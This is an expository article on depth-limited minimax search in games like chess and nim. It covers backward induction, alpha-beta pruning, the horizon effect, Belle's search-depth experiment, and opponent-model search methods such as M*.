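# Depth-limited minimax search as a model of strategic reasoning, compared with equilibrium and reflective reasoning

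## Games, game trees and the minimax value

Depth-limited minimax search is a method for choosing moves in two-player games such as chess and checkers. The player looks a fixed number of moves ahead, gives a numerical score to each position reached, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that leads to the best score for itself. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out the method for the electronic computers then coming into use. Donkers (2003), in *Nosce Hostem*, a doctoral thesis on game-playing programs, described it as still the most widely used technique of its kind.

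Depth-limited minimax approximates an exact method. In a small enough game, a player can look ahead to the end and needs neither estimated scores for unfinished positions nor beliefs about the opponent. Most of the disagreements about depth-limited minimax concern whether beliefs about the opponent become necessary when the look-ahead stops early, so this section describes the exact method first.

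### Players, moves and strategies

The games here have two players and are zero-sum, which means that whatever one player wins, the other loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives tic-tac-toe as a simple example, because any move that brings one player closer to winning brings the other closer to losing. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because both suspects get shorter sentences if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

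A game has perfect information if each player, when choosing a move, knows everything that has happened so far, as in chess. Poker has imperfect information because each player holds cards that the other cannot see.

A game tree is a diagram of all the positions in a game, with a branch for each legal move. The tree for tic-tac-toe starts with nine branches, one for each empty square. A ply is one move by one player. Chess players often count White's turn and Black's reply together as one move, so when they look three moves ahead, they are looking six plies ahead.

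A strategy is a complete plan that names a move for every position in which the player might have to choose. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins a point if they differ. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, consider a version in which the second player sees the first player's coin before choosing. The first player has two strategies, heads and tails. The second player has four, because a plan must cover both what to do after heads and what to do after tails. One of these four, showing the opposite of the first coin, always wins. If the players show their coins at the same time, the second player has no strategy that always wins.

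### Nim with five matches

Donkers uses nim-5, a game small enough to solve on paper. It starts with five matches. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches, and whoever takes the last match wins. The game can play out in 13 ways, the shortest lasting two plies and the longest five.

Backward induction solves the game by working from the last moves back to the first. Apt and Simon state it as an algorithm. The algorithm finds a position from which every move ends the game and picks the ending that is best for the player whose turn it is. It then assigns the result of that ending to the position, deletes the branches below it, and treats the position as an ending. It repeats these steps until only the starting position is left.

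In nim-5 this goes quickly, since all that matters is how many matches are left and whose turn it is.

With one, two or three matches left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, the player to move loses, because any move leaves one, two or three matches and the opponent takes the rest. With five left, the player to move can win by taking one match, which leaves the opponent with four. Taking two or three instead would let the opponent take the rest and win.

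| Matches left | Result for the player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | take 1 |
| 2 | win | take 2 |
| 3 | win | take 3 |
| 4 | loss | none |
| 5 | win | take 1 |

So taking one match is the only winning first move. After the opponent replies, the first player takes all the remaining matches.

To write the same reasoning as mathematics, count a win for the first player as +1 and a loss as −1, and let $v(P)$ be the value of a position $P$. If the game is over at $P$, then $v(P)$ is the result. Otherwise

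$$v(P)=\begin{cases}\max_m v(P_m) & \text{if the first player is to move}\\[2pt] \min_m v(P_m) & \text{if the second player is to move}\end{cases}$$

where $P_m$ is the position after move $m$. The first player wants the number high and the second wants it low, hence the alternation of maximum and minimum and the name minimax. At the start of nim-5 the three moves have values +1, −1 and −1, and the maximum is +1. That number is the minimax value of the game: the result when both sides play perfectly to the end.

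### What the minimax value guarantees

In a game solved to the end, a first player who follows the minimax plan gets at least the minimax value, whatever the second player does. The minimum in the formula therefore need not be a prediction that the second player will play well. In nim-5, for example, a first player who takes one match and then clears the table wins against an expert, a child, or someone who has read the plan beforehand.

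The general statement runs over whole strategies. Let $p(s_1,s_2)$ be what the first player receives when the players follow strategies $s_1$ and $s_2$. For each $s_1$, find the worst that any $s_2$ can do to it, and then choose the $s_1$ whose worst case is best:

$$\max_{s_1}\,\min_{s_2}\; p(s_1,s_2)$$

Apt and Simon call a strategy that achieves this maximum a security strategy. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, backward induction finds one for each player. The first player's strategy guarantees them at least the minimax value, and the second player's strategy guarantees that the first gets no more than that value.

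A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. In matching pennies, if the opponent always shows heads, the best response for the player who wants a match is to show heads. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, each a best response to the others. In nim-5, the winning plan forms an equilibrium with any plan for the second player, who loses regardless and so cannot gain by changing. Like nim-5, a zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all give the same payoffs, and each player's strategy in any of them is a security strategy.

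Outside zero-sum games the guarantee is much less useful, and beliefs about the other player matter again. In the centipede game, which Apt and Simon present in a six-turn version, two players alternately choose to stop or to continue. If the first player stops at once, the payoffs are 1 and 0. If both continue to the end, they are 6 and 5. By backward induction, the first player should stop immediately, because whoever moves on the last turn would stop, so the other would stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. Stopping secures 1, but it is a poor choice if the other player is likely to continue for a few turns. Robert Aumann showed that the backward-induction result follows if the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality (each is rational, each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on), at least when no ties leave a player indifferent. This is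 a strong assumption, and the first player in nim-5 does not need it.

Even in nim-5, the minimax value is only a floor on a player's result. It does not measure how much the player could win from an opponent who makes mistakes. Suppose the first player has correctly taken one match, so that four remain. All three replies have the same minimax value, a loss, so exact minimax gives the second player no reason to prefer one to another. But if the first player will pick legal moves at random from now on, the replies differ. If the second player takes one match, three remain, and two of the first player's three possible moves are blunders, so the second player wins two times in three. Taking two matches gives an even chance, and taking three gives none. A second player who knew this about the opponent would have a clear reason to take one, which the minimax values do not show.

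### When a player cannot see everything

When both coins are shown at once in matching pennies, neither heads nor tails is a useful security strategy like the one in nim-5, because each loses a point in its worst case. A player can instead use a mixed strategy, which chooses between moves with set probabilities, for example heads 60% of the time and tails 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that an opponent who can predict the choice will win, so the choice should be unpredictable even to the player who makes it.

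The best mixture here is to play heads and tails with equal probability, which makes the average result zero whatever the opponent does. If both players mix in this way, each is playing a best response to the other, so this is a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value in this sense if players may randomise. A player can still guarantee at least this value, but only on average over many plays rather than in every play.

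A player who departs from the mixture can be exploited. If a player shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who wants a match and knows the percentages does best by always showing heads. The opponent then wins 60 rounds in a hundred and loses 40, an average gain of 0.2 points per round. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses, compared with equilibrium play, against an opponent who knows it and responds best. The 60–40 mixture has an exploitability of 0.2, and "always heads" has an exploitability of 1. The first player's winning plan in nim-5 has an exploitability of zero, because it wins even if the opponent knows it.

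Analysing card games also requires information sets, which are groups of positions in the game tree that a player cannot tell apart. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, illustrates the idea with Kuhn poker, a miniature game in which the dealer gives each of two players one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. A player who holds the Queen does not know whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so these two positions belong to the same information set. A strategy has to name one choice (or one mixture of choices) for the whole set, because the player cannot act differently at different positions within it. In a game of perfect information, every information set contains a single position.

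The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts backward induction to finite games of perfect information. The plain form that solves nim-5 can fail in other games because a position may have no fixed value that a player could assign to it and carry back up the tree.

### Trees too large to finish

Chess has perfect information and its rules force every game to end, so it has a minimax value too. Any position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a position in which each side can force at least a draw. Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper. Apt and Simon, following later historical work, report that the paper contains only the idea, and that László Kalmár seems to have given the first rigorous statement and proof at the end of the 1920s.

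Shannon describes a chess game between two players who could carry out the calculation. They would draw for colours and look at the pieces, and then one would resign or they would agree on a draw.

Nobody can carry out the full minimax calculation for chess. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities. Forty such pairs give $10^{120}$ lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, though the division gives about $10^{106}$. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that hardware has since become about $10^{8}$ times faster, which is still far too little.

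Many different orders of moves lead to the same position, so chess and Go have fewer positions than lines of play, but still too many to list. Shannon put the number of chess positions at roughly $10^{43}$ and dismissed as unfeasible a dictionary with the correct move for each. A 19×19 Go board has $3^{361}$, or about $1.74\times10^{172}$, arrangements of black stones, white stones and empty points, according to MathWorld. Only about one in eighty of these is legal, which leaves roughly $2.08\times10^{170}$ positions. John Tromp computed the exact number in 2016, and the Chessprogramming wiki prints it in full.

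Some games can be played perfectly without any search. Shannon's example is general nim, played with several piles, where a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary shows whether a position is won or lost. No such formula is known for chess, and Shannon doubted that one would ever be found. Computers have also solved some games that are far from trivial; Donkers lists connect-four, nine men's morris and awari. In the last few moves of a chess game, the remaining tree can be small enough to search completely. For most of a chess game, though, a player has to choose without knowing the minimax value of any available move, and so without the guarantee that exact values provide.

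When a game tree is too large to search completely, approaches differ in what they assume about the opponent. Depth-limited minimax assumes that, within the search depth, the opponent picks the moves that are worst for the searcher according to the searcher's own scores. Search with an opponent model replaces that assumption with an explicit description of how this particular opponent chooses moves, and looks for the best response to that description. A player who aims for equilibrium makes no guess about the individual opponent and tries to find a strategy that no opponent could exploit by much. In reflective reasoning, the player considers that the opponent may also be thinking about them, and so asks both what the other side will do and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "What are the other players thinking?"

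## Depth-limited minimax: how it picks a move and what it assumes about the opponent

Depth-limited minimax runs the same calculation as backward induction, but starts from estimates instead of the results of finished games. A player can therefore use it in the middle of a chess game, when the end is too far ahead to calculate.

The exact and estimated versions of minimax have different origins, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Minimax*. Von Neumann's 1928 version uses exact values from positions where the game is over. Émile Borel probably had the basic idea before him, according to a 1983 thesis by Jaap van den Herik that the wiki cites. Norbert Wiener suggested using rough scores for positions a few moves ahead in *Cybernetics* (1948). Shannon presented his chess paper the following year, with enough detail for someone to write the program.

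### Scoring a position

The rough scores come from an evaluation function, a rule that gives an unfinished position a number without searching further. Shannon's example for chess is a weighted sum. The player subtracts Black's count of each feature in the table from White's, multiplies each difference by that feature's weight, and adds up the results.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
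| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

If White is a rook up and two pawns down, the score is about 5 − 2 = +3. The 200 for the king outweighs everything else on the board, so checkmate always decides the score. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates and offered the formula only as an illustration.

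It is not clear what a score of +3 means. Kaindl (1988) wrote in *Minimaxing*, a review of the method's theory and practice, that there was no satisfactory theory of these numbers, only the intuition that better positions should get higher ones. Minimax needs little more than that, because finding maxima and minima only requires comparing scores. Doubling every score, or compressing the scores while keeping their order, would not change the chosen move. If a method averages scores, the distances between them matter too.

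Counting pieces is misleading in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen takes Black's, White is a queen ahead only until Black recaptures. Shannon therefore wanted to apply the evaluation function only in quiet positions, and Kaindl reports that most programs follow captures past the depth limit before scoring. Programmers call this extra step quiescence search, and the basic method does not include it.

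### Working back from the scores

Let $e(P)$ be the score of position $P$ from the searcher's side, and let $v_d(P)$ be the value that a search of $d$ plies gives to $P$. Then $v_0(P)=e(P)$, and for $d\geq 1$

$$v_d(P)=\begin{cases}\max_m v_{d-1}(P_m) & \text{if the searcher is to move}\\[2pt] \min_m v_{d-1}(P_m) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

If the game ends before the depth limit, the true result replaces the score. The searcher plays the move $m$ with the highest $v_{d-1}(P_m)$. Shannon called this a type A strategy if it searches every legal move to the same depth, and a type B strategy if it examines only the moves that look plausible.

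Stanford's *Games*, a set of lecture slides for an AI course, gives an example in which the searcher has three moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the search stops after those replies.

| Searcher's move | Scores after the two replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −50, 50 | −50 |
| Middle | 1, 3 | 1 |
| Right | −5, 15 | −5 |

The searcher assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lower score, so it plays the middle move, which has the highest minimum.

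### Alpha-beta pruning and iterative deepening

The searcher can still choose the middle move after looking at only four of the six scores. Suppose it examines the middle move first and finds that it is worth 1. It then looks at the left move, where the first reply scores −50. The left move cannot be worth more than −50, whatever the second reply scores, so the searcher can drop it. It can drop the right move for the same reason once it sees the reply that scores −5.

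Alpha-beta pruning applies this shortcut throughout the tree. Abramson (1986), in *Control Strategies for Two Player Games*, describes it as keeping two bounds. Alpha is the value the searcher can already secure elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the value the opponent can already hold the searcher to. Once a position's value is certain to lie outside these bounds, the search skips the rest of the tree below it. The bounds start at minus and plus infinity and tighten as the search goes on, so the shortcut never changes the final value.

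The number of scores the searcher can skip depends on the order in which it tries the moves. Going through the example from left to right requires five scores instead of four, and it would require all six if the 15 came before the −5.

With $b$ legal moves in every position, plain minimax scores $b^d$ positions at the depth limit. If the searcher always happens to try the best move first, alpha-beta scores only

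$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

positions, a formula that the Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* gives. This grows like $b^{d/2}$, so perfect ordering roughly doubles the depth that a searcher can reach with the same effort. Sturtevant (2013), in lecture slides on the algorithm, gives $b^{3d/4}$ for average ordering. (Abramson attributes the $b^{d/2}$ figure to the average case, but Sturtevant and the wiki reserve it for perfect ordering.) With 30 legal moves and a depth of six plies, plain minimax scores 729 million positions. Alpha-beta scores about 4.4 million with average ordering and about 54,000 with perfect ordering.

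MIT's *Minimax Properties* (2004), a page of course notes, gives the example of a program that examines 10,000 positions per second and has 100 seconds per move, so it can examine a million positions before moving. With 30 legal moves per position, it can search four plies with plain minimax, or seven with alpha-beta and perfect move ordering.

A program with a time limit does not know in advance how deep it can search. Iterative deepening solves this by searching to depth 1, then starting again to depth 2, then to depth 3, until time runs out. The program then plays the move chosen by the deepest completed search. Abramson credits Chess 4.5, a leading program of the 1970s, with first showing the advantage of iterative deepening in games. The repetition adds little work because each search is much larger than the one before. In plain minimax with 30 moves per position, all the shallower searches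 together add only about 3% to the work of the last one. They also help the program choose a good first move to try, which makes alpha-beta more efficient.

Alpha-beta pruning depends on both players ranking positions by the same scores, which one tries to maximize and the other to minimize. Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, gave the imagined opponent its own strategy and found that pruning is then impossible in the general case. This gives programmers a practical reason to keep the standard assumption about the opponent, even if they do not believe it.

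### The reduced game

Donkers describes the searcher as solving a reduced game, which is the original game with some lines of play cut short. The evaluation function supplies a provisional payoff where a line is cut short, while lines that reach the end of the game keep their true payoffs. His definition also lets the reduced game leave out some legal moves, which covers Shannon's type B. Depth-limited minimax solves the reduced game exactly, so its moves are good in the original game to the extent that the reduced game matches the original.

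His example is again nim-5, the game with five matches. He cuts the game off after two plies and gives each unfinished position a payoff of $1/(6-n)$ for the first player, where $n$ is the number of matches taken so far.

| First move | Opponent takes 1 | Opponent takes 2 | Opponent takes 3 | Value of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| take 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1 (game over) | −1 |
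| take 3 | 1/2 | −1 (game over) | not possible | −1 |

Taking one match has the highest value and is the only winning move in the full game. The search returns 1/4 instead of the true value of +1, but this error doesn't change which move it picks. All six unfinished positions in the table are wins for the first player, who is about to move with three or fewer matches left. The evaluation function gives all of them positive scores, and the searcher can identify the moves to avoid from the two cells where the opponent takes the last match.

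If the search of the same game stops after one ply and uses the same formula, taking one match scores 1/5, taking two scores 1/4 and taking three scores 1/3. The searcher takes three, and the opponent takes the last two and wins. The formula gives higher scores to positions with few matches left, which are good for whoever moves next. That player is the searcher after two plies but the opponent after one.

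The value of a reduced game can therefore be far from any outcome of the real one. The one-ply searcher secures 1/3 in the reduced game but loses the real one. Abramson calls minimax an algorithm when it runs on a complete tree, where it always finds the best move, and a procedure when it runs on estimates, where it sometimes does not.

### The opponent inside the search

The recursion implies a model of the opponent without describing one separately. When a searcher with depth limit $d$ considers a move $m$, it takes the minimum of $v_{d-2}$ over the opponent's replies. An opponent who searched $d-1$ plies from the position after $m$, using the same evaluation function with the signs reversed, would make the same calculation and choose the same reply. The imagined opponent is therefore also a depth-limited searcher, with a depth limit of $d-1$ instead of $d$.

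The same argument applies further down the tree. For a searcher that looks four plies ahead:

| Whose turn | How far the imagined player looks |
|---|---|
| Searcher, now | 4 plies |
| Opponent's reply | 3 plies |
| Searcher's next move | 2 plies |
| Opponent's next reply | 1 ply |
| Position at the depth limit | score only |

Each imagined player assumes that the next one searches less deeply than it does. The searcher's imagined opponent believes it faces a two-ply player, who believes it faces a one-ply player. The chain ends in a score that involves no reasoning about any player. The wiki's pseudocode implements this as two short functions, one for each side, which call each other with the depth reduced by one each time.

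Real players do not search less deeply as the game goes on. If the opponent is an exact copy of a four-ply searcher, it looks four plies ahead from its own turn, one ply past the point where the searcher stopped. It may reject the reply the searcher expected because of what it sees at that fifth ply. The searcher therefore always slightly underestimates how far ahead the opponent looks, even when the opponent is a copy of itself.

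The searcher can also mispredict its own later moves. As Donkers notes, a program starts a fresh search at every turn. At its next move, a four-ply searcher can see two plies past its old limit, but its first search assumed that it would choose that move by looking only as far as the old limit. Suppose it chooses a move because the search shows it winning a rook on its next turn, for a score of +5, while the best alternative is a quiet move worth +1. The opponent replies as expected. The new search shows that taking the rook would lose the queen three plies later, so the searcher leaves the rook alone. It chose its first move for a capture that it never makes, and it may be worse off than if it had played the quiet move. Programmers call errors of this kind the horizon effect.

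None of this arises in a game solved to the end, because the imagined opponent can see everything the real one can and the searcher has no reason to change its plan later.

### A guarantee or a belief

Accounts of minimax justify its assumption about the opponent in two ways. One is that the searcher does not know what the opponent will do and so prepares for the worst. According to the Stanford slides, if we could read the opponent's mind we could exploit what we learned, but we cannot, so we assume the worst case. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, likewise write that the basic assumption of minimax is that the player knows nothing about how the opponent decides.

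On the other reading, minimax assumes that the opponent is like the searcher. Donkers writes that it assumes an opponent with the same evaluation function and search method, and that this is unlikely ever to be true except in endgames. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020), a paper on opponent modelling in a real-time strategy game, groups minimax with methods that assume the other player uses one's own algorithm. Carmel and Markovitch also took this view in a 1994 report, and they blamed the assumption for minimax programs playing the same way against a novice as against an expert.

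The two readings lead to the same calculation because, in a zero-sum game, the reply that the searcher scores as worst for itself is also the one that an opponent using the same scores would like best. But the readings have different implications when the opponent plays a different reply.

If the guarantee is real, an unexpected reply can never hurt the searcher. This is true in a solved game such as nim-5, and also in the reduced game if we count provisional payoffs. In the Stanford example, the searcher plays the middle move and expects the reply that scores 1. If the opponent chooses the reply that scores 3 instead, the searcher does two points better than it expected, measured in provisional payoffs.

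In the real game, the opponent may have chosen that reply because it looked further ahead and saw a forced win. The searcher's scores would then show a blunder where there was none. The minimum of 1 was a lower bound on the searcher's scores, not on the result of the game, which is what the opponent was playing for. A depth-limited search therefore guarantees a result only along lines that it follows to the end of the game, such as a forced checkmate within the depth limit.

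A weaker guarantee survives if the errors in the scores have a known limit. Suppose that $e(P)$ uses the same scale as the true value $v(P)$ and is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. Taking maxima and minima cannot enlarge the largest error, so the value of each move is also off by at most $\varepsilon$. The searcher may then overrate the move it picks by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best move by $\varepsilon$, which means that

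$$v(\text{chosen move})\;\geq\; v(\text{best move})-2\varepsilon$$

If the only results are −1, 0 and +1 and the error bound $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/2, the searcher plays perfectly against any opponent. This makes precise Abramson's point that the procedure approaches optimal play as the estimates approach exact values. It is probably the best theoretical argument for the method, because it assumes nothing about the opponent. But nobody has such a bound for chess. The piece-counting formula can be wrong by the whole value of the game when a forced mate lies just past the depth limit.

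The belief reading also has a problem, because the belief is nearly always false and the method still works. A chess program that beats a human player has usually been wrong about how that player chooses moves, so its success must come mostly from good scores and deep search rather than accurate prediction. The belief reading is still the better guide to where the method fails. The searcher can choose a losing move if the real opponent sees further than the imagined one, and it plays too cautiously if the real opponent is careless. In the Stanford example, the right-hand move averages 5 against someone who picks replies at random, while the middle move averages only 2.

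The notes from MIT describe minimax as optimal against an optimal opponent, or against one with the same strategy. This is correct for a complete tree, since an opponent who also searches to the end is optimal. At a depth limit the second claim fails, because the searcher's model of the opponent looks one ply less far ahead than an identical opponent would. Depth-limited minimax picks the move with the best worst-case value in the reduced game and relies on the evaluation function for everything outside it. Programmers who want a better model of the opponent can replace minimax's implicit model with an explicit one.

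### What an extra ply is worth

The practical case for the method is that a faster computer can search deeper and so play better. In 1982, Ken Thompson measured the effect of depth with Belle, the first computer to reach a master's rating at chess. He played six versions of the program against each other, identical except for search depth, which ranged from three to eight plies. Kaindl reprints the results as Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them.

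| Search depth | Rating | Gain over the version one ply shallower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 plies | 1091 | – |
| 4 plies | 1332 | 241 |
| 5 plies | 1500 | 168 |
| 6 plies | 1714 | 214 |
| 7 plies | 2052 | 338 |
| 8 plies | 2320 | 268 |

The average gain is about 250 rating points per ply. A player rated 250 points higher should score about 81%, and the eight-ply version did slightly better than that, beating the seven-ply version 16½ to 3½. All the versions used the same evaluation function, so none of the gain came from better chess knowledge at the depth limit.

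The experiment's design may have inflated the result. An eight-ply search assumes that its opponent searches seven plies with the same evaluation function, and in the match between the two deepest versions that assumption was correct. Except when moves tied, the eight-ply version could predict the next reply perfectly, while the seven-ply version wrongly assumed a six-ply opponent. The deeper version had the same advantage in every pair of neighbouring versions. The tournament therefore cannot show how much of the 250 points came from searching deeper and how much from having an unusually accurate model of the opponent.

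Some evidence also comes from games against opponents that were not copies of the program. Kaindl considered Thompson's figure consistent with experience in computer chess tournaments, where programs meet rivals with different evaluation functions, though he doubted that anyone could use it to work out how fast a machine would have to be to beat the world champion. He thought the benefit of depth was similarly dramatic in checkers and in kalah, a board game played with stones. Abramson describes an early four-game match between the ITEP program, which searched every move, and the Kotok-McCarthy program, which searched only selected moves. ITEP drew both games in which it looked three plies ahead and won both in which it looked five plies ahead, though four games is a very small sample. In some games and positions, however, searching deeper makes decisions worse.

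Shannon expected type A to be slow and to play weakly, and he preferred to search only plausible moves. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* credits alpha-beta and its refinements with making the brute-force approach very successful from the 1970s to the present. Hsu's university lecture notes, *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, call alpha-beta the standard procedure for solving two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. *History of Chess Engines* (2026), a blog post, counts minimax, heuristic evaluation and quiescence among the major ideas in modern engines and traces all three to Shannon's paper.

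The evaluation function has changed much more. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, began scoring positions with a small neural network in 2020 but kept its alpha-beta search. Leela Chess Zero, another engine, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines more often and averages the scores it finds instead of taking a strict minimum over the opponent's moves. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* still puts Monte Carlo tree search in the same class as minimax, because in both methods the player's own algorithm chooses the opponent's moves.

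## Searching with a model of the opponent

Minimax uses the searcher's own scores to choose the opponent's replies. A player who knows how the opponent actually chooses can use that knowledge instead, and sometimes win because of it. Donkers illustrates this with nim-5. Suppose the first player never takes three matches, and the second player knows it. After the correct opening, which leaves four matches, exact minimax rates all the second player's replies equally. But taking one match wins, because the first player will not take the remaining three and has to leave one or two for the second player.

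Chess programmers already use such knowledge, but without changing how the search picks the opponent's replies. The team behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked with grandmasters who had studied Kasparov's games, and Donkers thinks this helped considerably. Before a tournament game, programmers may pick openings that a particular opponent has handled badly, adjust the evaluation function, or set a contempt factor, the score at which the program accepts a draw. The program might then accept a draw in a slightly better position against a strong opponent, or play on in a slightly worse position against a weak one.

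There is also a theoretical case for changing the search itself. A program tries to beat its current opponent, and optimal play may not be the best way to do that. At a depth limit, assuming the worst reply mostly guarantees only provisional payoffs, so a searcher seems to give up very little by assuming a predicted reply instead.

### Predicting the reply

In 1993, two groups independently worked out how to search with a model of the opponent: Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa, and Iida, Uiterwijk, van den Herik and Herschberg in Maastricht. The Maastricht group called the method opponent-model search. At positions where the opponent is to move, the searcher assumes the opponent will choose a move using its own evaluation function and search depth.

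The searcher needs two evaluation functions, its own $e$ and the opponent's $e_{\text{op}}$. To keep the signs simple, both count from the searcher's side, so the opponent prefers low values of $e_{\text{op}}$. The searcher first runs ordinary minimax with $e_{\text{op}}$ to find the value $w(P)$ that the opponent would give each position. It then uses these values to find its own values $v$:

$$v(P)=\begin{cases}\max_m v(P_m) & \text{if the searcher is to move}\\[2pt] v(P_{m^*}),\ \ m^*=\arg\min_m w(P_m) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\\[2pt] e(P) & \text{at the depth limit}\end{cases}$$

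Only the middle line differs from minimax. If the opponent rates two replies equally, the searcher assumes the opponent will choose the one that is worse for the searcher. If the opponent searches less deeply than the searcher, the searcher uses ordinary minimax for positions beyond the opponent's search depth.

Suppose the searcher has two moves, A and B, with these scores:

| Searcher's move | Opponent's reply | Searcher's score | Opponent's score (lower is better for the opponent) |
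|---|---|---|---|
| A | first reply | 8 | 3 |
| A | second reply | 4 | 5 |
| B | any reply | 6 | 6 |

Minimax gives A the value 4 and plays B. Opponent-model search predicts the first reply to A, because the opponent prefers 3 to 5. It therefore gives A the value 8 and plays A.

If the prediction is wrong, the searcher gets 4 instead of the 6 it could have had. If the prediction is right with probability $p$, A is better on average when $8p+4(1-p)>6$, which means $p>1/2$.

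Iida and colleagues defined two quantities that describe this bet. The possible gain is how far the predicted value exceeds the minimax value, here 8 − 6 = 2. The risk is how much the searcher loses, compared with minimax, if the opponent replies according to the searcher's scores instead, here 6 − 4 = 2. In a simple choice like this one, the prediction has to be right with a probability above

$$\frac{\text{risk}}{\text{risk}+\text{possible gain}}$$

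If the good outcome of A were worth 7 instead of 8, the searcher would need to be right more than two-thirds of the time. The Maastricht group also designed variants that limit the losses caused by a wrong model.

Both groups pointed out that opponent-model search never returns a lower value than minimax, because no predicted reply can be worse for the searcher than the worst reply. But as Donkers notes, this does not show that the searcher plays better. The value is higher because the searcher has made a more optimistic assumption about the opponent, and the scores may be wrong.

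### The cost in pruning

Alpha-beta pruning would save work in the example. Once minimax has computed that B is worth 6, it can drop A as soon as it evaluates the reply worth 4. Opponent-model search cannot drop A at that point, because the opponent might not choose that reply even though it is bad for the searcher. It first has to determine which reply the opponent likes best.

A program can still do some pruning, because it predicts the opponent's move with an ordinary minimax search on the opponent's scores, and that search can use alpha-beta. In the version that Donkers prefers, the program runs such a search at each of the opponent's positions and then looks only at what follows the predicted move. On random game trees eight plies deep with four moves per position, this took about three times as many evaluations as plain alpha-beta. A chess program using this method searched about one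 ply less deeply in the same time.

Carmel and Markovitch found that a program can prune more if the two evaluation functions never differ by more than some amount $\delta$ at the depth limit. Then $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in the tree, so the opponent's value for a position gives upper and lower bounds on the searcher's value. The program can skip a position once these bounds show that the position cannot affect the choice.

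Under this condition, the searcher's ordinary minimax value also lies within $\delta$ of $w$, so Donkers concludes that opponent-model search can raise the value of the starting position by at most $2\delta$. Pruning therefore works best when the two players nearly agree about every position, which is also when a model of the opponent is least useful.

### Opponents with models of their own

In plain opponent-model search, the opponent believes that the searcher shares its evaluation function. Carmel and Markovitch's generalization, M*, allows the opponent to hold other beliefs about the searcher. They define a player as a strategy together with an opponent model, and the opponent model is itself a player. A strategy can consist of an evaluation function and a search depth. The chain of nested models ends with a player who has no separate opponent model and uses ordinary minimax.

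Number the players from the outside in. Player 0 is the searcher, player 1 is the searcher's model of the opponent, player 2 is the searcher as player 1 imagines it, and so on to player $n$. If each value $v_i$ counts from the point of view of player $i$, then above the depth limit every player except the last calculates

$$v_i(P)=\begin{cases}\max_m v_i(P_m) & \text{if player } i \text{ is to move}\\[2pt] v_i(P_{m^*}),\ \ m^*=\arg\max_m v_{i+1}(P_m) & \text{if the other side is to move}\end{cases}$$

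At the depth limit, player $i$ uses its own evaluation function. With $n=0$ this is minimax, and with $n=1$ it is opponent-model search.

A chess example shows what the second level adds. The opponent can either offer a pawn as bait or play a safe move. The position is worth −5 to the searcher if it takes the pawn, +1 if it declines, and 0 after the safe move. An opponent who expects good play will not offer the pawn, because the searcher would decline. Plain opponent-model search with these scores therefore predicts the safe move and values the position at 0. But an opponent who thinks the searcher only counts pieces and will take anything on offer expects −5 for the searcher, and so offers the pawn. A searcher whose model includes this mistaken belief can predict the offer and decline it, so it values the position at +1.

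The program can nest models in a chain of any finite length, which must end somewhere to give the calculation a starting point. Donkers notes that the number of recursive calls in the simplest version of M* grows exponentially with the number of levels. A second version goes through the tree once and keeps one value for each player in the chain, so it visits fewer positions but makes more evaluations.

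### Careless opponents and uncertain predictions

These methods assume that the searcher can predict a reply exactly. In 1983, Reibman and Ballard had proposed a model of an opponent who sees the same scores as the searcher but sometimes makes mistakes. Donkers gives their formula. Rank the opponent's replies from best to worst for the opponent, and let $s$ be a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how reliable the opponent is. The probability of the reply with rank $r$ is

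$$\Pr(r)=\frac{(1-s)^{r-1}}{\sum_j (1-s)^{j-1}}$$

An opponent with $s=1$ always plays the best reply, and the method becomes minimax. As $s$ approaches 0, the opponent comes close to choosing at random. The value of a position where the opponent is to move is the average value of the replies, weighted by the probability that the opponent plays each one.

In the earlier example with $s=1/2$, the opponent picks the reply worth 4 two times in three and the reply worth 8 one time in three, so A is worth about 5.3 and the searcher still plays B. Under this model, the searcher never prefers A to B, whatever the value of $s$, because the opponent always picks the better of its two replies more than half the time. To justify A, the searcher needs a reason to think that this particular opponent prefers the worse reply.

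Donkers criticizes the model because it depends only on the ranking of the moves, so the opponent is as likely to miss an obvious recapture as a deep combination. He also objects that the ranking takes account of the opponent's own later mistakes, as if the opponent foresaw them and made them anyway. He knew of no practical game program that had used the method.

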